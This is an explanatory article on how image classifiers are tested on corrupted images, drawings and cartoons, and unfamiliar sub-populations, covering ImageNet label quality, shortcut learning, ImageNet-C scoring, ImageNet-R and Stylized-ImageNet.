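# Testing image classifiers on unfamiliar textures and unfamiliar sub-populations

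## What these tests ask of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "dog", "cat" or "fire engine". Engineers train a neural network to do this by feeding it many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the ones people supplied. They then count how often it is right on images that were not used in training but normally come from the same collection. In use, a classifier also receives pictures that differ systematically from that collection, a difference researchers call a distribution shift.

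A classifier might learn the class "dog" from photographs of only poodles and terriers, then be tested on a blurred photograph of a poodle, a cartoon of a poodle, and a sharp photograph of a Dalmatian. Most people would easily recognize all three as dogs. The classifier may get any of them wrong, and a mistake on one is little evidence of how it will do on the other two. Blur damages a photograph that would otherwise be familiar. The cartoon replaces fur with ink and flat colour, so its texture (the surface pattern that stays much the same across a region) is new. The photograph of the Dalmatian is ordinary, but the dog belongs to a sub-population (a subset of the class sharing some property) that the training images left out.

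### ImageNet and its scores

Most tests of this kind borrow their classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs arranged by WordNet, a database that sorts word meanings into a hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the collection grew to about 14 million images under 21,841 concepts. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the smaller set that an annual competition drew from it. That set has had the same 1,000 classes since 2012. About 1.28 million of its images are for training, 50,000 are for validation and another 100,000 are for testing. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so most papers report scores on the validation images.

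ImageNet's organisers queried image search engines with the name and synonyms of each class, in English and in translation, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) points out that the workers were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and still found 410 renditions, meaning depictions such as drawings or toys, among the 31,448 images with a single valid label. If the training images are similar, a model trained on ImageNet alone has had only a little practice with cartoons.

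ImageNet has 120 classes for dog breeds but no general "dog" class, because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) merges related classes into broader ones, then trains a model on some of the original classes within each broader class and tests it on others. In the paper's example, a model trained on poodles and terriers must recognise Dalmatians as dogs.

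A classifier scores every class and ranks the classes by score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-ranked class is the recorded label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the recorded label is among the five highest-ranked classes. Each error rate is 100% minus the corresponding accuracy. If a classifier ranks "Norfolk terrier" first and "Norwich terrier" second for a photograph of a Norwich terrier, the result counts as a top-1 error but is correct under top-5.

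Russakovsky and colleagues ranked competition entries by top-5 error, which allows a classifier five guesses per image, because the labels were incomplete. An image might show a strawberry and an apple but be labelled only "strawberry", and a classifier can't tell which of the two the annotator chose. Top-1 accuracy has since replaced top-5 error as the main metric, and Volkov and colleagues call it the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. Top-5 scores are useless on tasks with five or fewer classes because they are always perfect.

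Both scores treat the recorded label as correct, but it is often wrong. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the validation labels incorrect, including the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes. The competition's organisers had found far fewer errors, only five in the 1,500 test images they checked by hand. The two groups checked different images, and Volkov and colleagues also rewrote many class definitions, which probably explains part of the gap. Some mistakes are also too hard for a casual checker to spot. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, and the annotators could identify it only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

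### The models

Three types of model recur in the literature.

A convolutional network passes the same small filters over every part of an image and builds larger patterns out of local ones, layer by layer. The usual reference model is ResNet-50, a 50-layer member of the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. (Their "shortcut connections", which carry signals past some of the layers, have nothing to do with shortcuts in the sense discussed below.)

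A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words, so any patch can affect any other from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) note in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a vision transformer has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network and must learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

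In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, a family of models, to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. A CLIP model classifies an image by comparing it with the written name of each class and picking the closest, so it needs no training on the class list. The part that processes images can be either a ResNet or a vision transformer.

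Differences in training data matter more here than differences in design. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, anyone can check whether the training images include cartoons or Dalmatians. CLIP's training images came from all over the web, where cartoon dogs are common, so a picture that is a shift for the ResNet-50 may resemble images CLIP was trained on.

### What a held-out test set can show

The standard check on a classifier is to hold back part of an image collection during training and test on that part. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) set out the reasoning in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Let D be the source of the images, treated as a probability distribution over pictures and their correct labels. Researchers want to know L_D(f), the probability that a model f mislabels a picture drawn at random from D. They have no access to D, so they draw a sample S and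 measure L_S(f), the share of pictures in S that f mislabels. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point. If f does well on S, it should do about as well on future pictures from D.

That is a useful thing to know, but it leaves open how the model reaches its answers. Suppose f labels a picture "dog" when it finds a muzzle, ears, legs and a tail in the right arrangement, and g does so when it finds a patch of curly or wiry fur. Their error rates can differ by no more than the share of pictures on which the two rules disagree:

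|L_D(f) − L_D(g)| ≤ P_D(f(x) ≠ g(x))

If D contains only clear photographs of poodles, terriers and some smooth-skinned animals, the rules might disagree on one picture in 200. Their accuracies then differ by at most half a percentage point. If they never disagree on pictures from D, no test set drawn from D can distinguish them, however large.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters controlled for position, so it had been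 using position. A person would almost certainly have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position. The result also depended on the network's design; Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have relied on position in this way.

Even "the same source" is only an approximation. Recht and colleagues tried to make a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, including the website, upload dates and instructions to workers, and found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original distribution. Volkov and colleagues cite their group's earlier finding of a systematic difference between ImageNet's training and validation images. So a held-out test set usually differs slightly from the training set, though seldom in a way that anyone chose or can describe.

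### Shortcuts and the intended rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training images themselves, such as "any picture with brown in it is a dog", since horses and sofas can be brown too. Other rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, for example when a network memorises individual photographs. This is overfitting, and an ordinary held-out test catches it. A shortcut passes both tests but fails on images from a systematically different source, where the rule the designers intended still works.

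On this definition, a shortcut can be highly accurate, and on data from its own source it may work as well as the intended rule. In a well-known example from the same article, a classifier recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach because it used grass as the cue for "cow".

Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what somebody intends the classifier to do. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier that must separate waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background is informative, but it is the wrong evidence if the task is to judge the bird. The reverse would be true if the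 task were to judge the habitat.

Some correlations, such as that between ducks and water, exist in the world and would turn up in any representative sample. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as when all the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures do. Collecting more pictures at random would weaken the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

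Texture is a harder case than either, because fur is a real and relevant property of dogs. Geirhos and colleagues locate the fault in treating one important attribute as the whole definition of the object. A rule based on fur might work well for a veterinary clinic that only handles photographs of real animals, but it would be a bad shortcut for a program that sorts picture books.

Ordinary training does little to discourage any of this. The network learns from labeled pictures, and the label "dog" doesn't indicate which part of the picture justifies it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common training objective also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that predicts the label.

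### Three pictures of a dog

With the intended rule in view, it is possible to say what each picture in the opening example tests.

The blurred poodle tests whether a classifier can still recognise a familiar kind of object in a familiar kind of picture after the image has lost some information. Blur is a corruption, meaning a fixed operation that damages an existing image, and it removes fine detail first.

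The cartoon poodle tests whether a classifier can recognise an object from its contours and the arrangement of its parts when its surface no longer looks like the real thing. People are very good at this. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that humans recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs.

The Dalmatian tests whether the classifier has learned what dogs have in common or only what poodles and terriers look like. The photograph is ordinary and its texture is natural, but the dog has a short, spotted coat and a different build.

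Suppose four classifiers do equally well on ordinary photographs of poodles and terriers, and each follows a single rule. The table shows how we would expect each to do on a moderately blurred image, a cartoon on a blank page and a Dalmatian standing on a lawn.

| Rule for "dog" | Blurred poodle | Cartoon poodle | Dalmatian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curly or wiry fur | Wrong, if the blur hides the curls | Wrong | Wrong |
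| Lawn in the background | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Outline of a poodle or terrier | Right | Right | Probably wrong |
| Arrangement of parts that all dogs share | Right | Right | Right |

Real networks combine many cues, so their results are never this clear-cut. Still, the table shows that success on one picture does not guarantee success on another. Both rules work on the blurred picture, but the lawn rule fails on the cartoon, while the Dalmatian is the only picture the outline rule gets wrong. After comparing several kinds of shift, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly concluded that robustness does not behave like a single quantity, although people often speak of it as one, like accuracy.

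Geirhos and colleagues say a good test needs a clear distribution shift, a well-defined intended solution, and a task on which most current models struggle. A poodle blurred into a grey smear has no intended solution, because the image no longer contains enough information to identify the dog. The cartoon may not be a clear distribution shift for CLIP. Tests soon stop meeting the third requirement as models improve, so Geirhos and colleagues expect tests to change too.

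Even on a good test, an answer may be marked wrong because the model used a shortcut, because the picture is ambiguous, or because the label is mistaken. Telling these apart takes further work. Volkov and colleagues estimate that test sets derived from ImageNet have label error rates between 1.7 and 5.8 times that of ImageNet's own validation set, measured on images where two large models agree on the answer.

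## Choosing a test: what changes in the image and what stays the same

The blurred poodle, the cartoon poodle and the Dalmatian are examples of corruption, rendition and sub-population tests, respectively. Testers get the images for each kind of test in a different way, which determines what they can conclude from a low score.

### Three definitions

A corruption test applies a known operation at a set severity to an existing image and keeps the label. Every damaged image therefore has a clean twin that shows the same object in the same pose against the same background. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set C of such operations. With f for the model and D for the source of ordinary images x and labels y, it is

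E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D}( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Ideally the average gives each operation the weight it has in real use. Adversarial robustness is instead the accuracy that remains when an attacker picks the worst small change for a particular classifier, whereas fog and camera shake don't adapt to the classifier.

A rendition test uses new images of the class, such as cartoons, whose surface statistics differ from those of photographs. No operation turns a particular photograph into a particular cartoon, so a cartoon has no matching clean photograph to compare it with.

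A sub-population test keeps ordinary photographs but changes which groups are present. Let P_g be the distribution of images from group g, such as one breed of dog, and let a_g be that group's share of the collection. The whole collection is a mixture:

P = Σ_g a_g P_g, where the shares a_g add up to 1

The groups make up different shares of the training and test images, but the distribution of images within each group, P_g, stays the same. For example, terriers may make up a larger share of the test images, but the same kinds of terrier photographs appear in both sets.

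Suppose the training images of dogs are 90% poodles and 10% terriers, and a model recognises 96% of poodles and 76% of terriers in new images. Its accuracy on a test set with the same proportions is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 76 = 94%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same model scores 86%. Anyone who knew the two group accuracies could have predicted this fall.

That calculation is impossible when a sub-population's share rises from zero. If the training images include no Dalmatians, an ordinary test set from the same source has none either, so its score can't be used to estimate accuracy on Dalmatians. Measuring that requires collecting photographs of them.

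The literature names these cases inconsistently. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, use "subpopulation shift" for changed shares and "domain generalization" for groups absent from training. Santurkar and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for absent groups too, so it is safer to look at the shares than at the name. Many real cases lie in between, as Koh and colleagues note, because a group may appear in training but very rarely. (A finer scheme divides sub-population shifts into four types.)

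### Corruption testing with ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test, by applying 15 operations at five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. That makes 75 damaged copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images in total.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
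| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these imitate a physical cause. For example, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and zoom blur comes from a camera moving rapidly towards an object. The operations don't quite match the definition. The fog program draws a new cloud for every image, and the files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the "Gaussian noise" set also has slight compression damage.

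The ImageNet-C protocol discourages training on its 15 corruptions and requires anyone who does so to disclose it. Earlier work had found that networks trained on one kind of blur did not cope with other kinds, so a model trained on the test's blur can score well without handling blur in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter. Training images collected from the web probably contain many of the test's corruptions anyway, which is why researchers later built LAION-C from more unusual distortions.

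To score a model, the tester measures its top-1 error E at each severity s of each corruption c. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the formula divides by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The result is the corruption error (CE), and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE):

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(model) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE_c

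Suppose a model's error on fog is 40%, 46%, 54%, 60% and 70% at the five severities, a total of 270. AlexNet's error on fog averages 81.9%, a total of 409.5, so the model's CE for fog is 270 / 409.5 = 66%. On brightness, suppose the model's errors are 27%, 29%, 31%, 34% and 39%, a total of 160. AlexNet averages 56.5%, a total of 282.5, so the model's CE for brightness is 57%. If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be about 61%. The errors at each severity are invented, but both CE values match the published ones for ResNet-50.

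Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, which means it makes, on average, about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. This is easily misread as its error rate, which averages about 61% on ImageNet-C. An mCE can also exceed 100%; SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4%.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also sets the weight of each corruption. Cutting average error by one percentage point lowers the CE by 1.8 points on brightness, where AlexNet does fairly well, but by only 1.1 points on impulse noise, where it fails 92% of the time. These weights don't reflect how often either corruption affects a deployed camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do. That is true for putting corruptions on a common scale, but a different baseline could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

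The mCE also mixes general accuracy with resistance to damage. A companion score, the relative mCE, subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c}(model) − E_clean(model)) / Σ_s (E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet))

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed images, with an average error of about 47% against 61%. But compression raises ResNet-50's error more. Its error rises by about 23 points from 23.9% on clean images, while AlexNet's rises by only 17 points from 43.5%, so ResNet-50's relative CE is 132%. Over all corruptions its relative mCE is 105%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two designs. A buyer who cares about the total number of mistakes needs the mCE, while an engineer who wants to know how much error the corruption added needs the relative score. The clean error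 should be reported with both.

### Whether synthetic damage predicts real damage

ImageNet-C is easy to produce because a program makes all its images, but the program's blur may not resemble a camera's. To check, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes, a set they called Real Blurry Images. They then compared ten models' error on these photographs with their average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

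Models rank in much the same order on the two sets, and the two error rates correlate at about 0.88. However, the best training method cut ResNet-50's error on synthetic blur by 20 percentage points (from 65% to 45%), while its error on real blur fell by only 7 (from 58.7% to 51.7%), about a third as much. The improved model did slightly worse on clean images, so none of the gain on real blur came from better general accuracy.

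With 1,000 photographs, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Seven of the ten models score between 54% and 57% on real blur, so their order within that range means little. In the published comparison, the four separate blur figures for ResNet-152, a larger model, are corruption errors rather than error rates, though the average beside them is correct.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had been much more pessimistic about synthetic tests. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images and natural if the images are unmodified. They measured the effective robustness of 204 models, meaning how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test exceeds what its accuracy on the standard test predicts. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated at only 0.24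 with effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built by repeating the original procedure.

The two findings are compatible because the target datasets differ. Recht and colleagues collected ordinary, sharp photographs, on which tolerance to blur gives a model little advantage. Real Blurry Images contains the blur that the synthetic test imitates. Hendrycks and colleagues overstated their results in calling them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, since the direct check covered only one of four categories of corruption. Taori and colleagues accept that a particular corruption may predict a particular natural shift even though the average over many corruptions does not. In their data, brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but training on those two did not make models much more robust to new datasets.

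Weather has since had a check of its own. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took models trained on clear street scenes and compared their scores on artificially damaged scenes with their scores on streets photographed in bad conditions. The models did segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, so the results may not carry over exactly to classification. The average over 15 corruptions correlated at 0.76 with performance in real bad conditions. Single corruptions varied widely:

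| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Performance on synthetic frost predicted performance on real fog better than performance on synthetic fog did. Anyone worried about a specific condition should therefore use synthetic images of it to narrow down the candidate classifiers, then test the remaining ones on a few hundred real photographs.

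### How the three tests compare

A corruption test is more precise when each damaged photograph is compared with its clean original. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly but only 700 of the damaged versions, because it gets 120 wrong that it previously got right and 20 right that it previously got wrong. The drop of 10 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. With the same accuracies on two unrelated sets of 1,000 images, the margin would be 3.8 points, and matching the precision of the paired test would take almost three times as many images in each set. Pairing also identifies the photographs that the model misclassifies only after they are damaged. For renditions and new sub-populations, the best substitute is a matched baseline, which is accuracy on ordinary images of exactly the same classes, because some classes are much easier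 than others.

Severity is easy to set for corruptions, but the levels aren't comparable across operations, so level 3 of one may be far more destructive than level 3 of another. Cartoons have no such severity setting. In a sub-population test, the tester can change a group's share gradually or choose groups that are more or less like the familiar ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025) adds small adapters to an image generator so that the strength of a chosen change can increase smoothly. The generator must then leave the object's class and shape intact, which pixel corruptions do more easily.

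People must also be able to recognise the test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe ImageNet-C's damage as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", so a fair comparison needs a human score for each corruption and severity. For sub-populations, Santurkar and colleagues showed people unnamed groups of pictures from two broad classes, then asked them to sort pictures of subclasses they had not seen. Their accuracy fell only slightly on the new subclasses. Choosing between two groups is easier than the task the models faced, but the result shows that the new subclasses visibly belong with the old ones.

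Labels are uncertain in a different way in each test. A corrupted image keeps the original image's label, including any mistake. Renditions need new labels from people. When Hendrycks and colleagues assembled ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, paid workers picked out the correct pictures and graduate students checked them again. The researchers also avoided very similar classes, so that workers would not have to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. Images from new sub-populations are usually clear, but it can be uncertain whether they belong to the class. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen, which still counts as a phone for a classifier but counts as an anomaly for a program that looks for defects.

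If a model classifies a clean image correctly but fails on a corrupted copy, the corruption caused the failure, though the result doesn't show which lost detail mattered. A failure on a cartoon has several possible causes, since the artist may have changed the texture, removed the background and enlarged the eyes. A failure on an unfamiliar breed may come from its coat, its build or the places where people photograph it.

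Models also rank differently on the tests. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) trained small networks on 10,000 icons from technology companies. They withheld from training either every icon in Microsoft's style or 50 subtypes, such as ducks within the class "bird". A ResNet that scored 97% on new versions of familiar icons fell to about 58% in both cases. But a network that processes images at several scales scored 65% on the unseen style, compared with 49% for the most similar network, while the two scored nearly the same on unseen subtypes.

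### Borderline cases

Stylised photographs are the hardest to assign to one type of test. A style-transfer program repaints a photograph in the colours and brushwork of another picture. As with any corrupted image, the result can be compared with the original and the severity can be adjusted, but the program also replaces the texture, as a drawing does. Taori and colleagues list stylisation with noise and blur because a program makes it, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich treated it in 2018 as a test of style because of what it changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich still scored it like a corruption, at five severities, and ResNet-50's corruption error (CE) was 92%, higher than on any of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

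It makes sense to compare stylised photographs with their clean originals but report the score separately from the mCE, because averaging it with results for blur and noise could hide a texture problem. The score is also a poor substitute for one on real drawings, because a stylised photograph keeps the camera's perspective, the background and the subject's true proportions, all of which a cartoonist may discard. At high severities, stylisation also erases contours, so even a model that relies entirely on shape could fail.

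A plush dog counts as a rendition even in an ordinary photograph, because the object photographed is itself a depiction of a dog. Hendrycks and colleagues included "plush object" and "toy" among their search terms for ImageNet-R. A plush dog is a weak test of texture, though, since plush resembles fur and a model that relies only on fur texture might classify it correctly. An origami dog would be more informative. The label also needs thought, because ImageNet has a class for teddy bears, and "teddy" would be an understandable answer for a plush dog.

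Suppose all the stoves in the training photographs are steel and the test includes a clay stove. Although its surface is new to the model, this is a sub-population test, because the clay stove is a real stove in an ordinary photograph and belongs to a group whose share has risen from zero. It probably also has a different shape and stands in a different kind of kitchen. If the model fails, the tester can try it on photographs of steel stoves in similar kitchens. If it succeeds on those, the kitchen can't be the whole explanation, which leaves the material and the shape. People who cook on clay stoves should confirm the labels.

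A photograph of a foggy street in a country absent from training changes both the weather and the country. Fog is a corruption if a program adds it, but a photograph taken in real fog belongs to a sub-population. Santurkar and colleagues give unexpected weather as an example of a sub-population that training may miss. The tester can separate the effects of fog and country by using one test set for each combination. The accuracies below are invented.

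| | Clear | Foggy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar country | 90% | 78% |
| New country | 70% | 45% |

Fog alone lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the new country alone lowers it by 20. If the losses simply added up, accuracy on foggy streets abroad would be 58%. It is actually 45%, so combining the two changes lowers accuracy by another 13 points, which neither single test would have revealed. A tester with only the foggy pictures from abroad would know that accuracy had halved but couldn't tell why.

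Hendrycks and colleagues also changed one factor at a time, using photographs of shopfronts. A ResNet-50 trained on recent pictures from North America had an error of 27.2% on new pictures of the same kind. The error rose to 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and to 56.7% on pictures from France. For the foggy column, collecting pictures of real fog is worth the effort, because results on synthetic fog poorly predicted results on real fog in the street-scene comparison.

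The table below matches common worries about deployment to a test and to the images that make a fair comparison.

| Worry | Test | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras will shake or lose focus | Corruption test with several blurs, then a small set of real blurry photographs | Clean twins; for the real photographs, sharp ones of the same classes |
| Users will upload noisy or heavily compressed pictures | Corruption test with noise and JPEG compression | Clean twins |
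| Users will upload cartoons, paintings or pictures of toys | Rendition test, with each medium scored separately | Ordinary photographs of the same classes |
| The model may depend on texture | Stylised photographs at mild severities, then renditions with little texture | Clean twins for the stylised photographs; ordinary photographs for the renditions |
| New breeds or product designs will appear | Sub-population test with groups absent from training | New photographs of familiar groups in the same classes |
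| A rare group will become common | Sub-population test with changed shares | The model's accuracy on each other group |
| The product will launch in another country | Sub-population test with photographs from that country | The same classes at home |
| The launch country also has worse weather | Separate test sets for each combination of country and weather | Clear photographs from home |
| Someone will alter images to fool the model | Adversarial test, since none of the other three covers this | The unaltered images |

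## Testing on drawings, cartoons and stylised images

Testers can collect renditions that people drew, painted or sewed, or create them by running photographs through a program that makes them look drawn or painted. Collected renditions are closer to what users upload, but only converted photographs have an unaltered original to compare them with. Some collections sort their pictures by style, so that testers can train a model on some styles and test it on another.

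### Collected renditions

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found most of them by searching Flickr for a class name and a medium, such as "lighthouse cartoon". The media included graffiti, embroidery, tattoos, origami, sculpture and video games. People then filtered the results twice, and the second round also removed pictures with more than one valid label.

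Hendrycks and colleagues avoided very similar classes and favoured ones that artists often depict, such as strawberries rather than radiators. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can recognise drawings of radiators.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name and accepted only black-and-white results. They started with 100 images per class and deleted the irrelevant ones by hand. If fewer than 50 remained in a class, they added flipped and rotated copies. The paper gives the total as 50,000, though its counts of correct answers imply slightly under 51,000. Copies add little new information, so scores for classes with many copies are less certain than the number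 of images suggests.

AlexNet labels only 12.0% of these sketches correctly. It mistook an Afghan hound for a mop, which fits a reliance on surface pattern. It also mistook a stethoscope for a hook and a tricycle for a safety pin, probably because of the curved tube and a bent piece of the frame, so local shape can cause mistakes too. Wang and colleagues picked these examples from sketches that their own training method got right, so the examples don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

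ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, excluding mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class that contained the wrong pictures. At about 50 sketches for each of 200 classes, the shared drawings could make up as much as a third of ImageNet-R. Good scores on both test sets are therefore not independent evidence that a classifier can handle stylised images.

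### Scoring a rendition test

A model trained on ImageNet gives a score to each of 1,000 classes, so the tester first discards the 800 that ImageNet-R leaves out. If s_k(x) is the model's score for class k on image x, and R is the set of 200 classes, the prediction is

f_R(x) = argmax_{k∈R} s_k(x)

Without this step, the test can count a sensible answer as wrong. For example, "comic book" is a fair label for a page showing a cartoon dog, but that ImageNet class is not among the 200.

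The second step is to compute the matched baseline by running the model, with the same restriction, on the ordinary validation images of the same 200 classes. There are 50 per class, or 10,000 in all. The tester then reports both results and the gap between them. For ResNet-50, Hendrycks and colleagues found:

| Images | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of the 200 classes | 7.9% | 92.1% |
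| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Gap | 56.0 points | 56.0 points |

The relative accuracy is 36.1 / 92.1, or 39%.

Using the model's headline ImageNet accuracy as the baseline is a common mistake that understates the gap. ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ordinary images of all 1,000 classes, as Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues report in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Subtracting 36.1% from that gives a gap of 40 points, which is 16 too few. The 16-point difference arises because choosing among 200 well-separated classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and it has nothing to do with drawings.

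With a stronger model, the same mistake can hide the drop completely. Suppose a model scores 80% on photographs of 1,000 classes, 95% on photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, and 80% on ImageNet-R itself. The model seems unaffected by renditions if we compare the two 80% scores, but its accuracy on the 200 classes has fallen by 15 points.

The gap is also misleading on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which had an error of 25.1% on the photographs and 68.6% on the renditions. It makes more mistakes than the standard network on both sets, but its gap is much smaller, at 43.5 points against 56.0, because its error rose more on the photographs than on the renditions.

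The baseline has equal numbers of photographs per class, but a web search may return far more cartoons of some classes than of others. In that case, the tester should calculate accuracy for each class and average the results, so that the mix of classes doesn't affect the gap.

ImageNet-Sketch is simpler to score because it covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Testers can compare a model's accuracy on the sketches directly with its usual ImageNet accuracy, without discarding any outputs.

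### Photographs repainted by a program

To build Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. They used a fast style-transfer method called AdaIN. One network turns the photograph and the painting into stacks of feature maps, each recording where a particular pattern occurs. The program then shifts and rescales each of the photograph's maps so that its mean and spread match those of the painting:

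AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is a map from the photograph, y is the corresponding map from the painting, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. A second network turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. The photograph's layout largely survives because the formula changes how strong each pattern is overall but not where it is strongest. The painting is chosen without regard to the class, so its brushwork and colours cannot be used to predict the label.

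The table shows top-5 accuracy for networks trained on one kind of image and tested on the same kind or the other. BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that can use only small patches of an image, and the number in each name is the width of the patch in pixels.

| Network | Train ordinary, test ordinary | Train ordinary, test stylised | Train stylised, test stylised | Train stylised, test ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
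| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs falls from 92.9% to 16.4% on stylised ones, a loss of 76.5 points. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reaches only 79.0% on new ones, so roughly 14 of the lost points reflect stylised images being harder to recognise in general. The other 63 or so reflect what the first network did and did not learn from photographs.

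In the other direction, the network trained on stylised images scores 82.6% on ordinary photographs, even though it has never trained on one. That is better than its score on stylised images. The asymmetry makes sense, because a photograph still contains the contours that this network learned to use, whereas a stylised image lacks the natural texture that an ordinary network expects. (Training on stylised images also makes networks favour shape over texture.)

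The 16.4% alone doesn't prove that stylisation removed texture as a useful cue, since a network might classify strange-looking pictures badly for other reasons. Geirhos and colleagues used the BagNets to check. A BagNet collects evidence for each class from each patch of an image separately, then combines it without regard to how the patches fit together. It can learn what elephant skin looks like but not that the trunk joins the head. Patches of 9 by 9 pixels contain little useful information except texture and fragments of edges.

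A network limited to 9-pixel patches reaches 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on stylised images. Each figure comes from a network trained and tested on the same kind of image, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. The stylised images are still recognisable, since a full ResNet-50 trained on them reaches 79.0%. Stylising must therefore remove most of the information in small patches while keeping much of the information in larger arrangements. The results for other patch sizes support this, because the drop in accuracy shrinks as the network uses larger areas of the image. The drop is 60 points for 9-pixel patches, 51 for 17-pixel patches, 37.5 for 33-pixel patches and 14 for the full network.

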